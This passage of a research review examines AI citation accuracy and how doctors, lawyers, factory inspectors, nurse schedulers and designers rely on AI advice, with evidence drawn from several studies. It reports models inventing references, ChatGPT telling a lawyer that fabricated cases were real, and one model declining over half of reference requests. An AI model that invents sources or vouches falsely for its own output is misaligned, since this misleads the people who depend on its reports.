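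Citations supported fewer of the models' statements when the models were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links worked and led to relevant pages about as often as before. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine too many pages. If so, a designer shouldn't take a long list of references as a sign of careful work.

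A statement can be well founded even if its citation doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that many claims had support in a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or in a page the assistant found but didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages, and these claims were the least accurate on average.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such mistakes through research tools in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its notes did not support. The rest matched its notes but had missing or incomplete citations, or came from notes without citations. Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, so an assistant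 may be more dependable on a single test report than on a team's whole research archive.

A source can also contain the right words but offer little evidence. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, only 18 of which discuss it substantially. Two tools quoted the articles word for word every time, and the third altered seven of its 101 quotations. But the tools classified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions. A design assistant could make the same mistake by quoting a guideline's passing mention of checkout buttons exactly and presenting it as a research finding.

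### Sources the AI did not use

To detect citations to sources that a model had not used, Khan and Bhuyan planted words from its answer in another passage, as in the Joker example. They calculated the effect as follows:

**Effect of planting = share of claims citing the altered passage − share citing that passage without the planted words**

In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model already cited for other sentences. The model cited all of these passages without the planted words and 79% to 90% of them with the words, so planting had not attracted those citations. If the citation rate without planted words were not subtracted, the 79% to 90% could be seriously misread as evidence that planting works.

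In the main version, the effect was 2.9% on questions based on general web pages, well below the rates for Wikipedia questions given earlier. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. These models were no better at citing the passages they used than the model they had started from, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

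Research on the inner workings of models suggests why a good answer may not have faithful citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that whether a model adds a citation depends on many small components, and that disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of its citations. Al Kalbani and colleagues interpret this work as showing that whether a model cites a passage is separate from whether its statement came from that passage.

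Outsiders can't run planting tests on a commercial assistant when it searches the web, because they don't control the passages it reads.

### Sources that do not justify the advice

Even if a source is real, accurate and relevant, the advice may not follow from it. The closest measurements come from medicine. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade Google's summaries for health questions against physicians' lists of what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness.

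A summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported its statements. One possible reason is that a summary can leave out what matters for a particular patient even when every statement matches its source. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of cited websites was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims.

Design teams rarely have an agreed list of what good advice should contain, but a designer can break a recommendation into its parts and ask what would support each one. For example, a recommendation might say "Move the checkout button above the order summary, because users finish checkout faster," and link to a published test.

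| Part of the recommendation | What it assumes | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| General finding | People finish checkout faster when they don't have to scroll to the button | A citation to tests that compared the two positions |
| Transfer to this product | Shoppers on this page will also finish faster | The team's own data |
| Choice of goal | A faster checkout is what the team should aim for | A decision by the team |

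For the general finding, the designer needs to know whether the source reports a test or only states a rule. A guideline that recommends putting buttons higher up doesn't show that anyone measured checkout times. Repetition can make a weak rule look stronger. In the weather study, one AI tool described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer, as several articles do, although the layer is dry in the original definition. An assistant could likewise find ten pages that repeat an untested rule about buttons.

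Suppose the cited test was sound. Moving the button up saved ten seconds for each shopper who had to scroll. In the test, 80% of shoppers had to scroll, so the average saving was eight seconds. The designer's page has a shorter summary and only 30% have to scroll, so the average saving there is three seconds. But the summary also contains a delivery warning, and after the change 5% of shoppers miss it, go back and lose a minute each. This loss also averages three seconds, so the change saves no time overall.

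**Average time saved = (share who had to scroll × time saved) − (share who miss the warning × time lost)**

The cited test is accurate, but the new layout saves no time on her page, because (0.3 × 10) − (0.05 × 60) is zero. She could learn the 30% and the 5% only from data on her own page.

The team's March test would give the recommendation some support, but not enough. Five of eight participants stopped scrolling before they reached the button. With so few people, the share of all shoppers who stop early could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. The recordings also show a problem with the old layout but don't show the effect of the new one. An A/B test would measure the time saved and the time lost together.

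Even a clear A/B test result doesn't settle which goal the design should serve. Suppose the new layout saves five seconds but raises the share of mistaken orders from 2% to 3%. A shop that wants quick sales might accept this, while one that pays for returns might not. Research can estimate the cost of a mistaken order, and the law may rule out some layouts, but the team still has to decide how much a shopper's time should count against her mistakes. At the Japanese advertising company, managers had made this kind of choice in advance by telling designers to beat a score.

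An assistant could make these limits clear by placing the link next to the general finding instead of at the end of the recommendation. It could state separately whether it has data on the team's own users and which goal it has assumed.

### Advice on taste and style

Sources may affect trust less when people see the advice as a matter of taste. Łajewska and Balog asked crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more. Some workers saw answers with a list of source passages, some with links from each statement to a passage, and some with a note on how broadly the answer covered the topic. Łajewska and Balog conclude that showing sources had the strongest effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions, and that people largely ignored sources on subjective ones.

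The numbers only partly support this conclusion. Workers switched from the worse answer to the better one in 27 of the 100 comparisons with links from individual statements, 23 of the 100 with the list of sources, and 19 of the 100 with the note on coverage. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The links and the list also appeared mostly with factual questions, while the note often appeared with matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. The finding about subjective questions comes from workers' written comments, and Łajewska and Balog call it preliminary.

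If designers react the same way, they will sometimes be right to ignore the source, because no study can show that a designer ought to like rounded corners. But advice about style often includes a claim that research can test. An assistant might recommend rounded buttons because they make a page feel friendlier. Researchers can test whether people in general find rounded shapes friendlier, and the team can ask its own shoppers. The team still has to decide whether the shop should look friendly rather than expensive or serious.

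A designer who dismisses the whole recommendation as a matter of taste could miss useful evidence about how shoppers will see the page. She could also trust it too much, since a citation can make people trust an answer more even if they never open it. For example, she might take a cited source about rounded shapes as proof that her shop needs them.

Examples may persuade designers more than sources do. Łajewska and Balog found that workers often put more trust in answers with specific examples, whether or not the examples were accurate. An assistant that shows three attractive pages with rounded buttons could convince designers without any evidence that the buttons helped.

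### Developers' rules and what models do

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, lists ways to limit the harm from mistakes, including trying to avoid factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. For citations, this implies that a model should give sources that support its statements and tell users when it has none.

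OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts covering the whole document, and another OpenAI model graded the responses. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o. This score combines many kinds of behaviour, including tone and safety, so it can't show how well a model cites. A model can also follow the rule to try to avoid errors and still make many of them. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, the cited page supported only 47.7% of GPT-5.4's statements.

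Models seldom respond that they have no source. When Topaz and colleagues asked models to supply missing references, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time. Every other model, including all of OpenAI's, declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did. The prompt pressured the models by asking for a complete reference, but for 50 of the 69 passages there was no real reference to find, because the missing one was a fake from a published paper.

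By declining, Opus 4.8 probably withheld some references that it could have given correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, yet it invented 13.0% of its references, not much more than the 10.2% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, while Opus 4.8 can't have done so in more than about 38%. When Opus 4.8 did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references.

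Google's health summaries lacked citations more often when a poor answer could do more harm. Agnoli and colleagues found no citations in 17.6% of summaries for high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

Telling a tool to flag missing evidence doesn't always work either. Al Kalbani and colleagues told their three tools to write "Not established by the provided sources" where evidence was missing, and not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles showed one. NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents, still reported "absolute consensus" on a point that one of the expert reviewers disputed. A designer who gives her assistant a similar instruction can't assume that it has evidence for every recommendation it doesn't flag.

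## Doctors, lawyers and other professionals shown or denied the evidence

Medical researchers can use cases with a known diagnosis, so they can measure how often people accept right and wrong advice, and whether this changes when the AI shows its evidence. Most design studies could not measure this.

### Doctors who had to read the citations

In most experiments on citations, few people opened the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made reading them part of the task. They asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant that uses RAG to search clinical guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer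 before they could keep or change their own. The software highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook to keep the publisher from influencing the physicians' judgments.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. They switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when only CORA was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own 65% of the time when only they were right (relative self-reliance), so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad.

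Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the advice.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: she switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: she gave up her answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who saw supporting evidence were much more willing to accept correct advice, and the difference was even larger for wrong advice. Reading the source did not protect them from accepting wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that answers the question, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

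The 65% comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have judged its citations generously. In that case, their ratings were partly a result of their trust rather than the cause of it.

Nobody in the experiment saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether the citations caused the rise in accuracy. Some of the rise may have come from thinking about the question twice. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA's search had found evidence that the software rated as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set, so doctors would often get weaker citations in practice.

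### Rejecting advice that was mostly right

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by accepting all of its answers. In 75 cases, the physician found no supporting passage and either CORA or the physician was right, but not both. CORA was right in 50 of these cases, and physicians kept their wrong answer in 33 of those 50.

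They could not have known this, because the researchers gave no feedback. A missing or unconvincing citation was a sensible reason to doubt CORA's answer, but not a good enough reason to prefer their own. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most raters found support and on 66% when they did not.

Other trials have also found that doctors leave good advice unused. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with their usual reference material, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why GPT-4 helped physicians so little, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression.

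GPT-4 helped more in a trial of 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Scores rose by 6.5 percentage points, and each case took about two minutes longer. Both trials compared having a chatbot with not having one, so they provide little evidence about the value of its reasons or sources.

Experience may affect who accepts bad advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that more experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than their juniors did, which is reasonable because juniors usually have more to gain from help. But individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment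 on breast imaging, residents with more training were swayed much less by an AI's risk estimate, although only 20 residents took part.

### Step-by-step reasons and ranked lists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) directly compares bare and explained AI advice. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

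| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the AI's diagnosis (top of the list for the ranked list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
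| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

(The ranges appear because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with sound and faulty explanations separately.)

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons for an AI's diagnosis were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasons helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes. The acceptance rates don't support this very well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons accepted more of the correct diagnoses, but they accepted wrong ones about as often as those who saw no reasons.

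The group with step-by-step reasons also had better advice, because GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason in steps and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, this group still did better. Its lead was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. So the reasons probably helped, but by less than the headline figure.

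The ranked list had a clearer effect on wrong advice. Radiologists accepted its top diagnosis in most cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. The list was wrong in seven cases and the single diagnosis in five. The additional cases may have been more misleading, but the gap between the two formats is very large.

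The radiologists rated the three forms about equally helpful, so their opinions gave no warning about the list.

### Preferring the reasoning but not the answer

Doctors who prefer an AI's reasoning don't always prefer to rely on its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked AI systems by their reasoning and by how much they would rely on their answers. They preferred the visible reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in 265 cases, but also ranked its answer first for reliance in only 57.7% of those cases. The rankings measure only what physicians said they would do.

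Much of the medical research measures only the trust that participants say they have. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on self-reports. Few of them could therefore have detected a display that increased doctors' trust without improving their choices.

### Earlier attempts to protect doctors from a bad model

Before language models became common, researchers mostly explained a medical AI's predictions by highlighting the parts of a scan that had influenced them. Regulators encouraged such explanations, hoping they would help doctors notice when a model was wrong.

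*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US. They diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Each then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations.

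| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations made no significant difference to the harm from the biased model, even though some clearly showed that it relied on the wrong information. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who took the highlighting seriously should have questioned the model, because bone density was irrelevant to the patient's breathing.

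Explanations of this kind have also added little when the AI was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw what the AI had focused on, but this further gain was not significant.

Qian Yang, an information scientist at Cornell University, and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians about how doctors settle disagreements with each other, Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague* reports. The doctors said they looked for published research and considered how good each study was and how closely it matched the patient. The team then built a prototype that showed relevant studies, with short summaries by GPT-3, next to the AI's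 suggestion. Doctors preferred this to an explanation of how the AI worked.

*Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes an attempt to help clinicians accept correct AI suggestions and reject errors. In a prototype study, clinicians in three disease areas found the idea promising, but the study could not show that they made better decisions. The CORA experiment came closer to testing that. Its physicians used the literature as Yang had hoped, but they also made mistakes by following it.

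### The same explanation in a factory and a hospital

Highlighting worked much better in a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at a Siemens electronics plant to inspect 200 product images each for defects such as missing parts. Every worker saw an AI score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). In half the experiment, the score came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the AI had detected a possible defect. The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays.

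They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

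Both groups did better with heatmaps. The factory workers accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice, while the radiologists accepted more of both. The radiologists' accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. They overruled wrong predictions less often with heatmaps, which may be due to chance but gives no sign that heatmaps helped them find the AI's errors.

A likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product, which Siemens gives its inspectors and the experiment also provided. If the heatmap marked a corner of a circuit board, a worker could look at the same corner in the picture and see whether a part was missing. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points still has to decide whether a shadow is a lesion. The UX evaluators in the experiment by Fan and colleagues faced the same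 difficulty with a user's tone of voice, and they accepted about a fifth of the false suggestions when given reasons.

The heatmap cost the workers no time. They spent about five seconds on each image with or without it.

### Nurse schedulers look at the explanation

An explanation can also draw attention away from the information people need to check a recommendation. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* recorded where 16 hospital staff looked as they considered AI suggestions for changing a rota. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts regularly, and four were nurses. Each person judged six suggestions without explanations and six with a few words of explanation underneath, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

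Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7. Yet they mostly spoke well of the explanations, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three did not notice them.

Eye tracking showed that the median share of viewing time participants gave to the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7% when these had explanations, and the share they gave to the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The researchers conclude that people read the explanations and treated them as reassurance instead of checking the rota.

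That may be right, but longer text takes longer to read, and this alone would reduce the rota's share of participants' time. The number of seconds they spent on the rota did not reliably fall. The researchers also did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so nobody knows whether the unchanged acceptance rate was good. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

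The same participants used forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need. A shaded band around the forecast showed its uncertainty, with a wider band meaning more uncertainty. Many people looked for the highest point of the band instead of the widest, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. Confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 when the band was present. One participant asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" A designer might ask the same about a score with a margin of error if the tool includes no guidance on when the margin should change her decision.

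### A lawyer who asked the chatbot

Lawyers can check AI-generated citations unusually easily, by looking up whether the court decisions exist. The best-known example of lawyers failing to do this is *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023. A passenger was suing an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

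The lawyer had enough doubt to ask, but he asked the system that had made the mistake. The invented citations had the usual party names, court and date, so he could not have told from their appearance that they were fake. He needed to look the cases up in a legal database.

A case like this shows how a check can fail, but not how often lawyers fail to check. Invented citations come to light when an opponent or judge looks for them, and nobody counts the ones lawyers remove before filing. Lawyers also have to read the decisions they cite, because a real decision may concern a different question or a higher court may have overturned it.

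### How the professions differ

These professionals differ in how easily they can judge evidence, what it costs them to check it and who answers for a mistake.

| | Can the expert judge the evidence at sight? | What does a check cost? | Who answers for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with cited passages | Partly, because a passage can be relevant without settling the case | Minutes of reading per case | The treating doctor and the hospital |
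| Factory worker with a heatmap | Usually, by comparing the spot with a faultless product | Almost nothing | The manufacturer |
| Nurse scheduler with a short reason | Partly, because the rota shows staff numbers but not everyone's wishes | A second look at the rota | The ward manager |
| Lawyer with cited cases | No, because an invented case looks like a real one | Minutes to find a case, longer to read it | The lawyer who signs the filing |
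| Designer with a cited guideline | For contrast or spacing, but rarely for how shoppers will behave | From seconds for contrast to weeks for an A/B test | Often the whole team |

The effort needed to check an AI's advice seems to matter across professions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to confirm independently. This fits the rule for when a check is worth the time. The factory workers could check the advice without extra time or effort, and they rejected nearly all the wrong advice.

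An easy check does not help people who don't know what to look for. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could see at a glance from the highlighting that the biased model was relying on bones. They may have assumed that the AI had found a connection they didn't know about, or they may not have understood that the highlighting was meant as a warning.

None of these experiments can show how responsibility changes reliance. The medical trials used written cases and stored scans, so no patient depended on the answer. Doctors may check more carefully in a clinic, or less carefully when they are busy. Some results suggest that professional habits carried over into the experiments. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions with or without heatmaps, which the researchers attribute to caution, because missing a lesion is worse than raising a false alarm.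 Three of the nurse-scheduling participants said that the risk of acting on a wrong output made them distrust the system, and one worried that blind reliance could harm patients.

Designers usually have no such agreement about which mistake is worse. Leaving a bad checkout button in place loses sales, and moving a good one wastes the developers' time. Designers may also be able to pass on responsibility, whereas a lawyer who blames a chatbot still has to answer to the judge. At the Japanese advertising company, P5 passed on responsibility by citing a winning score that P5 did not believe in.

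### Which results could apply to designers

The finding most likely to apply to designers is that wrong advice is harder to resist when it comes with evidence that seems to support it. Physicians have years of training in their subject and often use published research, and those in the CORA experiment had to read every passage. A designer who skims a guideline about checkout pages is less able to resist wrong advice.

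Whether apparent support would help or harm her overall depends on how good the assistant is. Suppose she and the assistant disagree, and one of them is right. If the assistant is right in a share *p* of these cases, her expected share of right decisions is

**(right advice accepted × *p*) + (wrong advice rejected × (1 − *p*))**

A designer who behaved like the physicians would accept 77% of right advice and reject 35% of wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it. Without apparent support, she would accept 34% of right advice and reject 92% of wrong advice. If the assistant were right in 80% of their disagreements, she would make the right decision 68% of the time with apparent support and 46% without it. If it were right in only 40%, she would make the right decision 52% of the time with apparent support and 69% without it. She would do equally well with or without apparent support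 if the assistant were right in about 57% of disagreements.

An experienced designer with a mediocre assistant could easily be below that point, and a novice with a good one would probably be above it, so the same citation could help the novice and mislead the experienced designer. This calculation assumes that the supporting evidence itself changed what physicians did, which the experiment couldn't establish. The rejection rates also come from fewer than 50 decisions.

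The factory result may apply to a narrower set of recommendations, those that a designer can check against a known standard. Many companies keep a library of approved buttons, colours and spacing. A tool could mark a button that departs from the library and show the approved version beside it, and the designer would see the difference as quickly as a Siemens worker sees a missing part. This would help with consistency and accessibility, but not with predicting how shoppers will react.

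The ranked list could plausibly pose a risk in design tools, many of which offer several options at once. If an assistant lists five possible reasons shoppers abandon the checkout page, the team may choose among them and never consider an unlisted one, such as a high delivery charge. Designers' habit of producing alternatives could protect them, but the radiologists were also trained to consider several diagnoses.

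The medical studies are a poor guide to how large the effects would be for designers. CORA's physicians gained almost 12 points on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, using an assistant that was right seven times out of eight. Few design decisions have a single correct answer. Yang's doctors wanted published studies because medicine has many trials on patients like theirs. A designer who asks for the same kind of evidence will more often get a rule of thumb, and her team's own recordings may be the closest evidence she has to a clinical trial.
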